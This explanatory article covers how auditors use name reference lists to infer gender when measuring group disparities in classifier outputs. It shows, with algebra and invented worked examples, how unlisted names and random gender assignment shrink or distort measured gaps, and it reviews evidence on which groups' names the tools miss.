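# Unlisted names and random gender assignment in measuring demographic disparities

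## How names are used to measure gaps between groups

An audit for group disparities checks whether a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, treats women and men, or people of different races, differently. The auditor needs to know the classifier's output for each person and the group that person belongs to. Organisations usually have the output, because their own software produced it, but they often have no record of the group. *What's in a Name* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) notes that many leading internet companies no longer require new users to state a gender. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) says that the main databases of scientific publications, including Scopus and Web of Science, have no verified gender field.

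Such records do contain names, so auditors look each one up in a reference list, a table showing how many people of each gender or race have that name, or what share of them do. They use first names to infer gender and mostly surnames to infer race. The gender lists include only women and men, so a person who is neither gets a wrong label or none. Every list also lacks some names, and how auditors handle the people with those names can change the size of the gap they find.

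### Three quantities in one audit

Suppose an employer screens CVs with a classifier that marks each applicant "shortlist" or "reject". The employer's file records each applicant's first name and result, but not their gender. If 500 women and 500 men apply and the classifier shortlists 200 of the women and 250 of the men, an auditor with this file can see which 450 of the 1,000 applicants were shortlisted, but not how many of them were women.

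The *true gap* is the difference in average output between the groups, computed from people's actual group membership. When the output is yes or no, a group's average is its selection rate, the share of its members who receive a yes. Here the rate is 50% for men and 40% for women, so the true gap is 10 percentage points.

The *measured gap* is the same difference computed from the auditor's labels. Suppose the reference list correctly labels 400 women and 400 men, and the auditor sets the other 200 applicants aside. The classifier shortlisted 180 of the labeled women (45%) and 200 of the labeled men (50%), so the measured gap is 5 points. This is only half the true gap, even though every label is correct, because the classifier shortlisted a much smaller share of the women set aside (20 of 100) than of the labeled women, while the share for men was the same in both groups (50 of the 100 set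 aside).

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group. In the example, the true ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, and the measured ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. In the US, a value below 0.8 is often treated as a warning, so the measured ratio puts this employer well above a threshold that its true ratio only just meets.

New York City has written the impact ratio into law. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and defines the ratio as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. In its example, a CV screener selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women a ratio of 0.979. The definition sets no minimum acceptable ratio. Employers may not use names to fill gaps in the audit data, because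 the city's guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), prohibits inferred demographic data. Name-based measurement is used in audits outside that law, such as research on science and the representation checks that Wang and colleagues say firms and public agencies run voluntarily.

### How a reference list comes about

The best-known American list of first names comes from the Social Security Administration, which counts the names on applications for Social Security cards, by sex and year of birth, for people born in the United States after 1879. According to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*, the agency removes hyphens and spaces, so Julie-Anne and Julieanne make one entry, but it counts different spellings such as Caitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelynn separately. Nobody edits the resulting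 list, so an entry may carry the wrong sex. "Unknown" and "Baby" also remain on the list, so a record in an auditor's file with "Unknown" in the name field can match an entry.

The Social Security Administration's list of baby names leaves out everyone born abroad and the many people born before 1937 who never applied for a Social Security card. To protect privacy, the agency also withholds any name with fewer than five occurrences in a year, so a name given to four American babies every year for a century would never appear.

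Hu and colleagues counted 98,400 distinct names in the files for 1880 to 2018, of which 10,773 had been given to both boys and girls. NameAlmanac's *US Baby Name Statistics*, an unofficial tally from the same files, lists 105,966 names up to 2025. About a fifth of those names have fewer than ten recorded births in all, so a name can be listed on very little evidence. Many researchers use only the 1,000 most popular names for each sex in each year. For births in 2025, those names cover only 76% of boys and 67% of girls, according to the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*.

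Other lists cover more names. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (Mueller and Stumme, 2016) compares the US Census Bureau's 1990 list, which has 5,163 first names and covers about 90% of the population, with a dictionary collected by the programmer Jörg Michael, which has 45,513 names from 51 regions of the world. In *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore merged 36 public sources into a list of more than 500,000 names. No list is likely to include every name, because there are so many rare ones. Hu and colleagues found 21 million distinct first names among more than 100 million Yahoo and AOL users, and 72% of those names occurred only once.

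A few thousand names cover most people, and the rest have millions of different names. The share of *names* that a list contains is therefore a poor guide to its *coverage*, the share of *people* to whom it gives a usable label. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), a study of names and citations, started from 422,812 distinct author first names and found an exact match in Wikidata, a free online database, for 5.4% of them. That low figure gives John the same weight as a misspelling that a single author used once.

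### From counts to labels

A list holds counts, and an audit that wants a single label for each person needs a rule for turning one into the other. The usual rule is a cut-off: the name gets a label if at least 95% of its bearers are of one sex. Prabhakaran and Rambow (2017), in *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power*, who labelled the senders of emails at the energy company Enron, express it as an ambiguity score:

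AS(n) = 100 − |m(n) − f(n)|

Here m(n) and f(n) are the percentages of men and women among people named n. The score is 0 when they are all of one sex and 100 when they split evenly; a score of 10 corresponds to the 95% rule. In 2018 American parents named 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys Avery (79.3% and 20.7%), which gives a score of about 41, so the name gets no label. Birth years also matter because a name can become more common for the other sex over time. The Enron emails date from 1998 to 2001, so Prabhakaran and Rambow counted only births from 1931 to 1977, to match a workforce aged roughly 24 to 67.

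Software packages hide this step. The free Python library gender-guesser looks names up in Michael's dictionary and, according to its documentation, PyPI's *gender-guesser*, returns "male", "female", "mostly_male", "mostly_female", "andy" or "unknown". "Andy", short for androgynous, means the dictionary lists the name as equally likely for either sex, while "unknown" means the name is not in the dictionary. The result can depend on the country. Jamie is classed as mostly female by default but mostly male for Great Britain. The library is also case-sensitive by default, so a file of lower-case names may look like a file of rare ones.

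The library did not always distinguish "andy" from "unknown." The version documented in PyPI's *gender-guesser* (2015) also returned "andy" for names missing from its dictionary, unless the user changed a setting. The developers separated the two in July 2016. Some researchers still choose to combine them. Wang and colleagues put both in one class of "gender-blind" names, which suits their question of whether a reader can tell from a name that someone is a woman. In an audit, though, combining them discards information about whether a name is androgynous or just missing from the dictionary.

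### Four problems under one heading

"Gender unknown" in a results table can mean that a name is *unlisted* (absent from the reference list in use), that it is *ambiguous* (on the list, but with substantial numbers of bearers in more than one group), or that the field is *blank* or holds only an initial. People with *wrongly labelled* names are not counted as unknown, because they receive a confident but false label, as when an American list labels an Italian man called Andrea as a woman.

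*The role of gender in scholarly authorship* (2012) is unusual in separating the reasons that authorships went unlabelled. It applies the top-1,000 Social Security names and the 95% rule to 3.6 million authorships (one author on one paper) in the JSTOR archive. A full first name was available for 77%. Of these, 73.3% received a label, 24.3% had unlisted names and 2.4% had ambiguous ones. As shares of all authorships, about 56% were labelled, 23% had no full first name, 19% had unlisted names and 2% had ambiguous ones. Androgynous names like Jody and Shannon, the most obvious weakness of the method, were the smallest unlabelled group.

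The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A longer list helps with unlisted names but not with ambiguous ones like Jody, which the person's country or decade of birth can sometimes settle. Neither remedy helps when an author gives only initials, as in "J. Smith". *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports 16.9% of first authors as gender-unknown, but that figure combines these authors with those whose names yield a low-confidence guess, so readers cannot tell how far a better list would reduce it.

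Wrong labels are harder to detect because they count towards coverage. They can be found only by checking the labels against people whose gender is known. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) checked the Social Security list, with a 95% cut-off, against a hand-labelled set of authors in computational linguistics and found a precision of 97.9%, or about one wrong label in fifty. This is a good result for one discipline, but it may not hold for a pool of applicants with names from elsewhere.

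### What an auditor can do with unlabelled people

Some auditors first search manually for people whose names don't yield a label. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* accepted a label when at least two of three lists agreed, then used manual searches for everyone else. This takes an afternoon or two for 200 applicants but isn't feasible for millions, so auditors with datasets that large have to choose from the following options.

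| Choice | Treatment of an unlabelled person |
|---|---|
| Random label | The auditor assigns a group by chance, usually with equal odds |
| Most common label | The auditor assigns the group that is larger among labelled people |
| Drop | The auditor removes the person and computes the gap from the others |
| Separate unknown group | The auditor keeps the person in a group of their own and reports its size and results |
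| Probabilities | The auditor counts the person partly in each group, in proportion to the estimated odds |
| Bounds | The auditor reports the lowest and highest gap that any assignment of the unlabelled people would give |

Research on science often drops people whose names can't be assigned a gender. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) used Genderize.io, a commercial service, to assign gender labels to 93.05% of authors and excluded the rest. It then kept only articles with at least two labelled authors, which cut the number of articles from 149,587 to 137,787.

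Tang, Ross and colleagues (2011), in *What's in a Name*, predicted the gender of Facebook users in New York City from a list of 3,327 American baby names and guessed at random for anyone whose name was not on it. The list contained the names of 55.2% of users, and 75.5% of all predictions were right. With a much larger list, which they built from Facebook profiles, coverage rose to 91.7% and accuracy to 92.6%. If a random guess is right half the time, accuracy for listed names was about 96% with both lists, so nearly all of the improvement came from guessing at random for fewer users.

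### Why labels are missing

The harm from missing labels depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, and the 200 unlabelled applicants can illustrate each one.

Suppose first that a faulty export deleted 200 names at random. The names are then *missing completely at random*, meaning that their absence is unrelated to anything about the applicants. The labelled women are a representative sample of all the women, so their selection rate is close to 40%, and the auditor's estimate is somewhat less precise but not biased. Names are seldom unlisted at random, because they vary with language, country and generation.

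In the next case, whether a name is missing depends only on information in the file (confusingly called *missing at random*). Suppose 600 people applied directly, with full names, and 400 applied through an agency that passes on only initials for half of its candidates, chosen without regard to who they are. The classifier shortlisted 160 of the 300 women who applied directly and 20 of the 100 agency women whose names are known. Pooling them gives the misleading 45% from before. But the file shows who came through the agency, so the auditor can count each agency applicant with a full name twice, to stand in for one without. The women's rate becomes (160 + 2 × 20)/(300 + 2 × 100), or 40%. The same calculation leaves the men's rate at 50%, so the measured gap returns to 10 points.

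Missing data are hardest to handle when they are *missing not at random*, meaning that their absence depends on the unrecorded fact itself, either the person's group or an outcome. *Men Set Their Own Cites High* (2016), a study of self-citation in the JSTOR archive, drops authors who give only initials and warns that this may exclude women disproportionately, particularly in early periods, when women may have published under initials to avoid discrimination. Excluding these women makes any count of women too low, but it does not by itself distort a comparison of rates. If they fared like other women, the rate among the women who remain is still correct. The measured gap is wrong when people who hide their names, or whose names are not on any list, also fare differently from others in their group.

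The auditor cannot determine this from the employer's records, which show that 70 of the 200 unlabelled applicants made the shortlist but not how many of those 70 were women. If 20 of the 100 unlabelled women and 50 of the 100 unlabelled men were shortlisted, the true gap is 10 points, and the weighting above recovers it. If 40 of the women and 30 of the men were shortlisted, the true gap is 2 points, but the weighting still gives 10.

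## A worked audit: what a random label does to the measured gap

An auditor who wants to keep every applicant in the count can toss a coin to assign a gender to each person whose name is not on the reference list. About half of those people get the right label. The other half are put in the wrong group, so some men's results count towards the women's average and some women's towards the men's. The two averages move closer together and the measured gap shrinks. Statisticians call this *attenuation*, and its size can be worked out with a few lines of algebra.

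### The attenuation formula

F is the share of women whom the classifier selects and M is the share of men, so the true gap is M − F. P_F is the share of people labelled women who are women, and P_M is the share of people labelled men who are men. We assume for now that the classifier selects women with unlisted names as often as other women, and men with unlisted names as often as other men.

The group labelled women is then a mixture. A share P_F of it has the women's selection rate and the rest has the men's:

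labelled women's rate = P_F × F + (1 − P_F) × M

The group labelled men is a mixture too:

labelled men's rate = P_M × M + (1 − P_M) × F

Subtracting the women's rate from the men's and collecting terms gives

measured gap = (P_F + P_M − 1) × (M − F)

When every label is correct, both shares are 1 and the measured gap equals the true gap. If half of each labelled group is mislabelled, the factor is zero, so the measured gap is zero whatever the size of the true gap.

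Suppose that women and men are equally numerous, that a share u of each has an unlisted name, and that the coin is fair. The list correctly labels 1 − u of the women, and the coin correctly labels another u/2. The remaining u/2 are labeled as men, and an equal number of men are labeled as women, so P_F is 1 − u/2. P_M is the same, so the factor is 2 × (1 − u/2) − 1, or 1 − u. If 30% of names are unlisted, the measured gap is 30% smaller than the true gap.

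Errors in the list itself make this worse. If one listed person in fifty has the wrong label, roughly the error rate found among computational linguists, the factor for u = 0.3 falls from 0.70 to 0.67.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves the same result in different notation. It uses α and β for the shares of each labelled group that belong to the other group, so the factor is 1 − α − β. The paper uses this factor to set targets. If the factor is 0.7, a developer who wants to keep the true gap below 5 points must keep the measured gap below 3.5 points. If α and β add up to 1, the labels carry no information about the group.

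All of this depends on the assumption about outcomes. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) uses the same factor and states that the model needs label errors to be independent. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives a lending example that shows how large the error can be when the assumption fails. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one, and an auditor guesses each applicant's race from the neighbourhood. The guess is right for 70% of each labelled group and the true gap is 40 points, so the formula predicts a measured gap of 16. The auditor instead measures a gap of 100, because everyone wrongly labelled as advantaged got a loan and everyone wrongly labelled as disadvantaged did not.

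### How a failing ratio passes

The pools of people below are invented, and their figures come from arithmetic and not from any study.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, half are women. The classifier selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, so the true gap is 10 points and the impact ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. In each group, 30% of applicants have unlisted names and are assigned a gender by a fair coin, so 85% of the people in each labelled group are labelled correctly. The selection rate for labelled women is 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 40%, or 31.5%, and the rate for labelled men is 38.5%. The measured gap is therefore 7 points and the measured ratio is 0.82.

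The employer now meets the 0.8 threshold, although the classifier and the applicants are the same. In this pool, the ratio reaches 0.8 once about 22% of names are unlisted. That share is realistic, since 24.3% of JSTOR authorships with a full first name had names outside the top-1,000 list.

### When one group is smaller

Assigning gender by a fair coin shrinks the measured gap more when the pool has many more men than women. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 applicants are women, and that 30% of each sex is again unlisted. The unlisted people are 60 women and 240 men. The coin labels half of each as women, adding 30 women and 120 men to the 140 listed women. The group labelled women now has 290 members, of whom 41% are men, while only 4% of the 710 people labelled men are women. The measured gap is therefore about 54% of the true gap.

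Other rules for the same 300 people give quite different results:

| Rule for the unlisted people | Labelled women who are women | Labelled men who are men | Share of the true gap kept | People labelled women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 59% | 96% | 54% | 290 |
| Coin that gives "woman" 20% of the time | 76% | 94% | 70% | 200 |
| Label everyone a man | 100% | 93% | 93% | 140 |
| Drop everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 140 |

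Weighting the coin to the true share of women brings the factor back to 1 − u. An auditor could estimate that share from the listed people, 20% of whom are women, provided that women's and men's names are unlisted equally often. Labelling every unlisted person a man preserves more of the gap than either coin, because the group labelled women then contains no men, and the group labelled men contains only 60 women alongside 800 men. However, this method undercounts women, at 140 instead of 200.

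### When people with unlisted names fare differently

The next example is a fraud filter that flags 10% of people with listed names and 20% of people with unlisted names, regardless of sex. Of 1,000 users, 200 are women, and 30% of each sex has an unlisted name. The filter flags 13% of women and 13% of men, so the true gap is zero.

Assigning gender to unlisted people with a fair coin creates a gap between women and men. The group labelled women consists of 140 listed women, 14 of them flagged, and 150 unlisted people, 30 of them flagged, which gives 44 flags among 290 people, or 15.2%. The group labelled men has 86 flags among 710 people, or 12.1%. The rates differ because the coin labels half of the unlisted people as women, although women make up only a fifth of the pool. Unlisted people, who have a high flag rate, therefore form 52% of the labelled women but only 21% of the labelled men.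 The filter does treat people differently by name, and perhaps by where they come from, but the audit reports this as a difference between women and men. A coin weighted to label 20% of unlisted people as women would have produced a flag rate of 13% for both groups.

The opposite error occurs when one sex has more unlisted names. Suppose the same filter screens 500 women and 500 men, with 40% of the women and 10% of the men unlisted. It flags 70 women (14%) and 55 men (11%), a true gap of 3 points. Dropping the unlisted people leaves a flag rate of 10% for both sexes, so the measured gap is zero. Assigning them a gender by fair coin gives, on average, 55 flags among 425 labelled women (12.9%) and 70 among 575 labelled men (12.2%), a measured gap of about 0.8 points.

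Random assignment therefore works slightly better here than dropping the unlisted names, but the auditor can't correct the remaining error with the attenuation formula. With P_F at 0.94 and P_M at 0.83, the factor is 0.77, and dividing by it raises the measured gap only to 1.0 point. The formula assumes that unlisted women are flagged at the same rate as other women, but in this pool the filter flags them twice as often.

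The auditor's file contains 300 listed women, 450 listed men and 250 unlisted people, with their flags. A pool of 400 women and 600 men, with a quarter of each sex unlisted, would also produce exactly this file. In that pool the filter flags 12.5% of each sex, so the true gap is zero. Assigning gender to the unlisted people by coin flip gives a measured gap of 0.8 points for either pool. To tell the two pools apart, the auditor needs information from outside the file, such as the number of women in the pool.

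### Noise from the toss

The error discussed so far is *bias*, which remains after averaging over many runs. A single run also contains *noise*, because the random gender labels could have come out differently.

Shrink the first pool to 400 applicants, 200 of each sex, with 120 unlisted names and selection rates of 30% and 40%. The measured gap still averages 7 points. For two groups of about equal size, the standard deviation that the coin alone produces is approximately

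(2/N) × √(k × r × (1 − r))

where N is the number of people, k the number of unlisted people and r the share of them whom the classifier selects. With N = 400, k = 120 and r = 0.35, this is 2.6 points. About two runs in three will land between 4.4 and 9.6 points, with no change in the applicants, the classifier or the list.

That is enough to decide the verdict. The impact ratio falls below 0.8 in roughly 38% of runs. An auditor who ran the script three times and kept the highest ratio would get one above 0.8 about 94% of the time. Fixing the random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of tosses) lets others reproduce the result, but the result is still one arbitrary draw.

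Adding applicants or averaging repeated runs reduces the noise but not the bias, which needs a different remedy. With 4,000 applicants the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points, and with 40,000 to under 0.3. Averaging 100 runs on the original 400 people also brings it under 0.3. In each case the result converges on 7 points, which is 3 points below the true gap.

### Half a woman and half a man

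Counting each unlisted person as half a woman and half a man, and giving each group half of that person's result, produces the coin's average without the noise but with all of the attenuation. In the pool of 1,000, the list labels 350 women, of whom the classifier selects 105, and 350 men, of whom it selects 140. The classifier also selects 105 of the 300 unlisted people. Each group therefore gains 150 people and 52.5 selections, so the women's rate is 157.5 out of 500, or 31.5%, and the men's is 192.5 out of 500, or 38.5%. These match the coin's average rates, though in lopsided pools the two methods can differ very slightly because the coin also varies the sizes of the groups.

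In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) asked each of four language models for 100 first names per occupation, across 45 occupations. They called a name unisex if fewer than 95% of its US bearers were of one gender, and split its count equally between male and female. These names are ambiguous rather than unlisted, but the arithmetic is the same. The split matters most where unisex names are common. For designers, 66% of the names from OpenAI's GPT-4o were unisex, so 33% of the total went to each gender. With that many unisex names, the measured female share had to be between 33% and 67%, whatever the other names were.

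Döll and colleagues found that the lists of names were more evenly balanced between the genders than the models' choices of pronouns, and the split of unisex names between the genders explains part of that. When they fitted a line relating the share of women among each model's names to the share of women in the US workforce for that occupation, the slope for GPT-4o was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the names followed the workforce exactly. The paper gives 23.1% as the overall share of unisex names in GPT-4's output, but it also says that the share for that model was at most 22% in any occupation, so the 23.1% probably belongs to GPT-4o. If unisex names were spread evenly over occupations and followed the same pattern as the others, the split would have lowered the slope from about 0.46 to 0.35, and most of the difference between the measured slope and 1 would not come from the split.

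The paper itself warns of a different distortion, in which an equal split may count too many unisex names as male because Americans now give them more often to girls. *GRADIEND* (2025), another study of language models, avoids this by using each name's actual proportions, so Skyler counts as about 38% female.

### Multiple imputation

Statisticians also fill in missing values at random, in a method called multiple imputation, but under stricter rules. They estimate each person's odds of being labelled a woman from the data, draw several complete sets of labels, compute the result for each set and combine the results. Counterintuitively, those odds must depend on the outcome under study, which here is whether the classifier selected the person.

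Among the listed people in the pool of 400, women make up 42 of the 98 selected (43%) and 98 of the 182 rejected (54%). A fair coin labels about half of the selected and half of the rejected unlisted people as women, which removes the gap among them. Suppose the auditor instead labels unlisted people as women with a probability of 43% for the 42 who were selected and 54% for the 78 who were rejected. On average, this labels 18 of the selected and 42 of the rejected as women. Adding the listed women gives 60 selected out of 200 women, or 30%, which restores the full 10-point gap. If the classifier selected listed women and men at the same rate, the two probabilities would be equal and the rule would not create a gap.

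D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023), in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, derive the requirement mathematically. In their example, an outcome rises by 2 for every unit of another variable, and 37.5% of that variable's values are missing. They fill in the missing values with random draws from a model that omits the outcome. The draws have the right spread, but the covariance between the variable and the outcome (a measure of how much they move together) falls from 2.5 to 1.75, and the estimated effect falls from 2 to 1.4. When the model includes the outcome, the estimate returns to 2.

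D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues describe an example of this mistake in medicine. The developers of QRISK, a widely used model for predicting cardiovascular disease, first imputed missing data without using the outcome. The coefficient for the cholesterol ratio, a known risk factor, was 0.00 for both women and men. After the developers corrected the imputation, it was 3.22 for women and 3.30 for men.

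A proper analysis must also report how much the results differ between runs. The usual formula, due to the statistician Donald Rubin, is

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where m is the number of completed datasets, W is the average of the ordinary squared standard errors and B is the variance of the estimates from one dataset to another. An auditor who publishes a single run treats guessed labels as if they were records and leaves out B. Good imputation software also varies the odds from run to run, since they are themselves only estimates.

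If the auditor has only labels and outcomes, multiple imputation reproduces the gap among listed people, which is the same gap the auditor would get by dropping everyone else. For the filter that screened 500 women and 500 men, it gives a gap of zero when the true gap is 3 points. It becomes useful when the file also has information about a person's sex or why the name is missing, such as country or the agency that sent the application.

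A fixed guess behaves differently from a random one if the auditor fits a regression. The auditor could code listed women as 1, listed men as 0 and unlisted people as ½, then fit a line to the selection rates in the pool of 1,000. The rates are 40% at 0, 35% at ½ and 30% at 1, so the line gives the full gap of 10 points, while half-and-half counting gave 7. The regression places unlisted people midway between the groups, whereas the count adds half of their results to each group's average. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show that the regression works in general if the fixed guess comes from a correct model, and that with a fixed guess the model must leave out the outcome. Including the outcome raises the estimate in their example to about 2.1.

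### How often auditors toss a coin

No one seems to have counted how many audits assign gender labels at random, and documented cases are rare. The standard tools don't do it. For a name it cannot place, gender-guesser returns "unknown", and Genni, a similar tool described in *The Legibility Gap*, returns a dash. An auditor who wants random labels has to program the assignment, and readers won't know about it unless the write-up mentions it.

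Recent research on science uses alternatives to random assignment. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) checked 17,772 authorships against two name lists in turn and kept the 1,326 (7.46%) that neither list resolved as a separate unknown category. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* dropped its 43,384 unlabelled authors. Tang, Ross and colleagues did assign gender at random to Facebook users whose names were not on their list, but they were testing how well names predict gender, not whether anyone treated women and men differently.

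The clearest documented use of random gender assignment in a study of group differences is Wang, Lee and colleagues' *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2023). They asked whether researchers in the JSTOR archive tend to write papers with people of their own gender. Their index is the chance that a man's co-author is a man minus the chance that a woman's co-author is a man. Gender was missing for 12.1% of authorships. They filled it in with ten sets of random draws that matched the mix of women and men in each field, and treated the result as a lower limit on the effect. They then filled it in with a second method designed to give a high estimate. The tendency remained statistically significant despite the missing data.

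The algebra supports their reading of the random draws as a lower limit. Either co-author in a pair may have a random label, so for two-author papers within one field, the draws would keep about (1 − 0.121)², or 77%, of the index if genders were missing at random. Matching the draws to each field also guards against the false gap that a fair coin produced with the fraud filter.

American colleges have faced the same choice with student records because the reporting form has only two gender boxes. NCES, the federal education statistics agency, told colleges in *Detailed Proposed Changes to Forms by IPEDS Survey Component* (2024) to allocate students of unknown gender to "men" or "women", and described splitting them by the reported proportion of men to women as a common method. Jenzabar's campus software does this in aggregate rather than student by student, according to its documentation,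 *IPEDS Settings*. Ohio State (2024) instead reports everyone whose legal sex is undeclared or X as male.

Whether a proportional split shrinks a gap depends on which proportion the college uses. If it splits unknown graduates according to the gender mix among known graduates, and unknown entrants according to the mix among known entrants, the difference in graduation rates remains, because the split depends on whether students graduated. If it uses the entrants' mix for both groups, the difference shrinks as it would if the college assigned gender by flipping a weighted coin.

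The agency has dropped forced allocation for its new admissions collection, which breaks down applicants and admitted students by race and sex. Since February 2026, colleges may leave the field for sex blank, and NCES (2026) omits the blank records from its analysis. AIR, an association of institutional researchers that had lobbied for the change, reports in its *ACTS Update* (2026) that the lack of an "unknown" category had created significant concerns about data quality.

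### The case for the coin

A defender of random assignment can say that it keeps everyone in the audit and favours no group. Dropping people can look like hiding them, and a rule such as "label everyone a man" is obviously biased.

Keeping everyone has some statistical value. If the 400 applicants are a random sample from a much larger pool, and the auditor wants the gap for the whole pool, dropping the 120 unlisted people gives an estimate centred on the true 10 points, with a standard error of 5.7. Assigning their gender by coin flip gives an estimate centred on 7, with a standard error of 4.8. The typical error, counting both bias and noise, is 5.6 points for the coin and 5.7 for dropping, so neither has much advantage in a sample this small. With 4,000 applicants, the typical errors are 3.4 and 1.8, and dropping is clearly better. An auditor who knows the attenuation factor can divide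 by 0.7 to remove the coin's bias, but at 400 applicants that raises the standard error to 6.8, compared with 5.7 for dropping.

If the list labels equal numbers of women and men, assigning gender to unlisted people with a fair coin gives each group, on average, the same number of them with the same results. Their contribution then cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's. On average, the measured gap is 1 − u times the gap among listed people, regardless of the unlisted people's results. The employer with 200 unlabelled applicants had a true gap of 10 points and a gap of 5 points among the labelled ones. Assigning the 200 by coin would have reduced the measured gap to 4 points on average, which is further from the truth than leaving them out.

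The coin gives each person the same odds, but it does not treat the two groups equally when their sizes differ, as the lopsided pool showed. *The gender gap in science* excluded 3.7 million authors because less than 95% of the people with their names were of one gender. It found that the excluded names had an average gender score of 0.47, where 0.5 is an even split. That average does not establish equal odds for researchers with those names, because the score describes everyone with the name in a database drawn largely from social media. In a field where a fifth of researchers are women, a name equally popular with both sexes will belong to a woman about a fifth of the time. The average also excludes unlisted names, which have no score.

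If unlisted people fare like others in their group, assigning their gender at random always makes the measured gap smaller, which favours the organisation under audit over the people it may have treated unfairly. The gap shrinks most for the organisation whose list misses the largest share of its people.

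## Whose names the lists miss: evidence from scientists and online users

An auditor who drops people with unlisted names, or who assigns them a gender at random and corrects the result with the attenuation formula, assumes that these people fare like others of their gender. Auditors can test part of this assumption without knowing anyone's gender. If lists missed people at random, a tool would label about the same share of people in every country, profession and generation, and the people it failed to label would do about as well as the rest. Recent studies of scientists contradict both predictions.

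### Coverage by country, field and career

In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang and colleagues ran gender-guesser on the names of 4.5 million scientists and used another program, Ethnea, to estimate each name's origin. Gender-guesser assigned a gender to about 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but to only about 10% of Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian names. Three other sources of labels, including Genderize.io and the merged list by Van Buskirk and colleagues, showed a similar pattern.

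A longer list cannot close this gap, because spelling a name in Latin letters can remove the part that shows gender. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of 张伟, a man's name, and 张薇, a woman's name, which both become "Zhang Wei" in English-language databases. If Wei is missing from a list, adding it makes the name ambiguous instead of unlisted, so the person still has no label.

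Kwiek (2026), in *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core*, studied 465,707 scientists who appeared on annual lists of the world's most-cited 2% between 2019 and 2024. Kwiek submitted their first names and countries to Genderize.io and accepted a label only when the service gave it a probability of at least 0.90. That left 118,514 scientists (25.45%) unlabelled, a figure that combines unlisted and ambiguous names. The share varied widely:

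| Group of scientists | Share unlabelled |
|---|---|
| China | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 51.5% |
| India | 31.2% |
| United States | 18.1% |
| Japan | 15.5% |
| Engineering | 37.2% |
| Clinical medicine | 18.3% |
| Social sciences | 11.8% |
| First published before 1990 | 21.1% |
| First published in 2010 or later | 33.0% |

Japan's figure is lower than the United States', so "East Asian names" is too broad a category for the names the tools miss.

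The unlabelled scientists also appeared on the lists less consistently. Kwiek's main outcome is membership of a "durable core" of scientists who appear on at least five of the six annual lists. Among labelled scientists, 24.2% of men and 21.2% of women belonged to it, a gap of 3.0 points. Kwiek's counts imply that only 15.6% of the unlabelled scientists did. Career length may explain some of the difference, since younger scientists are harder to label and have had less time to build up citations.

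Kwiek left the unlabelled scientists out of the comparison. Assigning their gender with a fair coin would have widened the measured gap to about 4.0 points. Women are only 21% of the labelled scientists, so the coin distorts the comparison as it did with the fraud filter in the worked audit. A coin weighted to give "woman" 21% of the time would have narrowed the gap to about 2.3 points. The measured gap can therefore be 2.3, 3.0 or 4.0 points, depending on how the analyst handles the unlabelled quarter of the scientists.

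Assigning gender at random also ignores the information in the tool's guesses. For Kwiek's study, a validator looked up 300 of the scientists on institutional and professional websites, without seeing the tool's answers, and could establish the gender of 259. Kwiek had discarded the tool's guesses for 52 of these because they fell below the 0.90 cut-off. Those guesses were right for 41 of the 52, whereas coin flips would have been right for about 26.

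In *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science*, Rusti, Hussain and colleagues (2026) could not assign a gender to 2,075,861 of 6,501,695 authors (32%) using the software that accompanies Van Buskirk and colleagues' list, even after trying every recorded version of each author's name. They filled in the missing labels by hand for authors at the top 25 universities who had more than 100 papers in leading journals and conferences. They kept the other unlabelled authors in the data but excluded them from comparisons by gender.

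That exception could affect Rusti and colleagues' results. They measure how much more likely a woman at a top university is to have many papers than a woman elsewhere, and do the same for men. Resolving labels only for the most prolific authors adds people to the count of high achievers without adding their less productive colleagues to the total. This makes the advantage of a top university look larger at that level of output, by an amount that depends on how many labels they resolved. Only 51 women and 293 men at the top ten universities had more than 125 papers, and the finding that women's advantage matches or exceeds men's at the highest levels of output depends on groups this small.

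### Wrong labels among the people whom tools do label

Coverage figures measure how many labels are missing, not how many are wrong. To measure wrong labels, Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals. Of these, 19,924 (14%) agreed to take a survey about their gender, race, national origin and other characteristics.

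The researchers compared the answers with the output of four gender tools: Genderize.io, M3-Inference, and the R packages gender and predictrace. They also tested four race tools: predictrace, the R package wru, and two ethnicolor models based on voter records in Florida and North Carolina. They left out anyone for whom a tool returned no label, so their error rates don't cover unlisted names.

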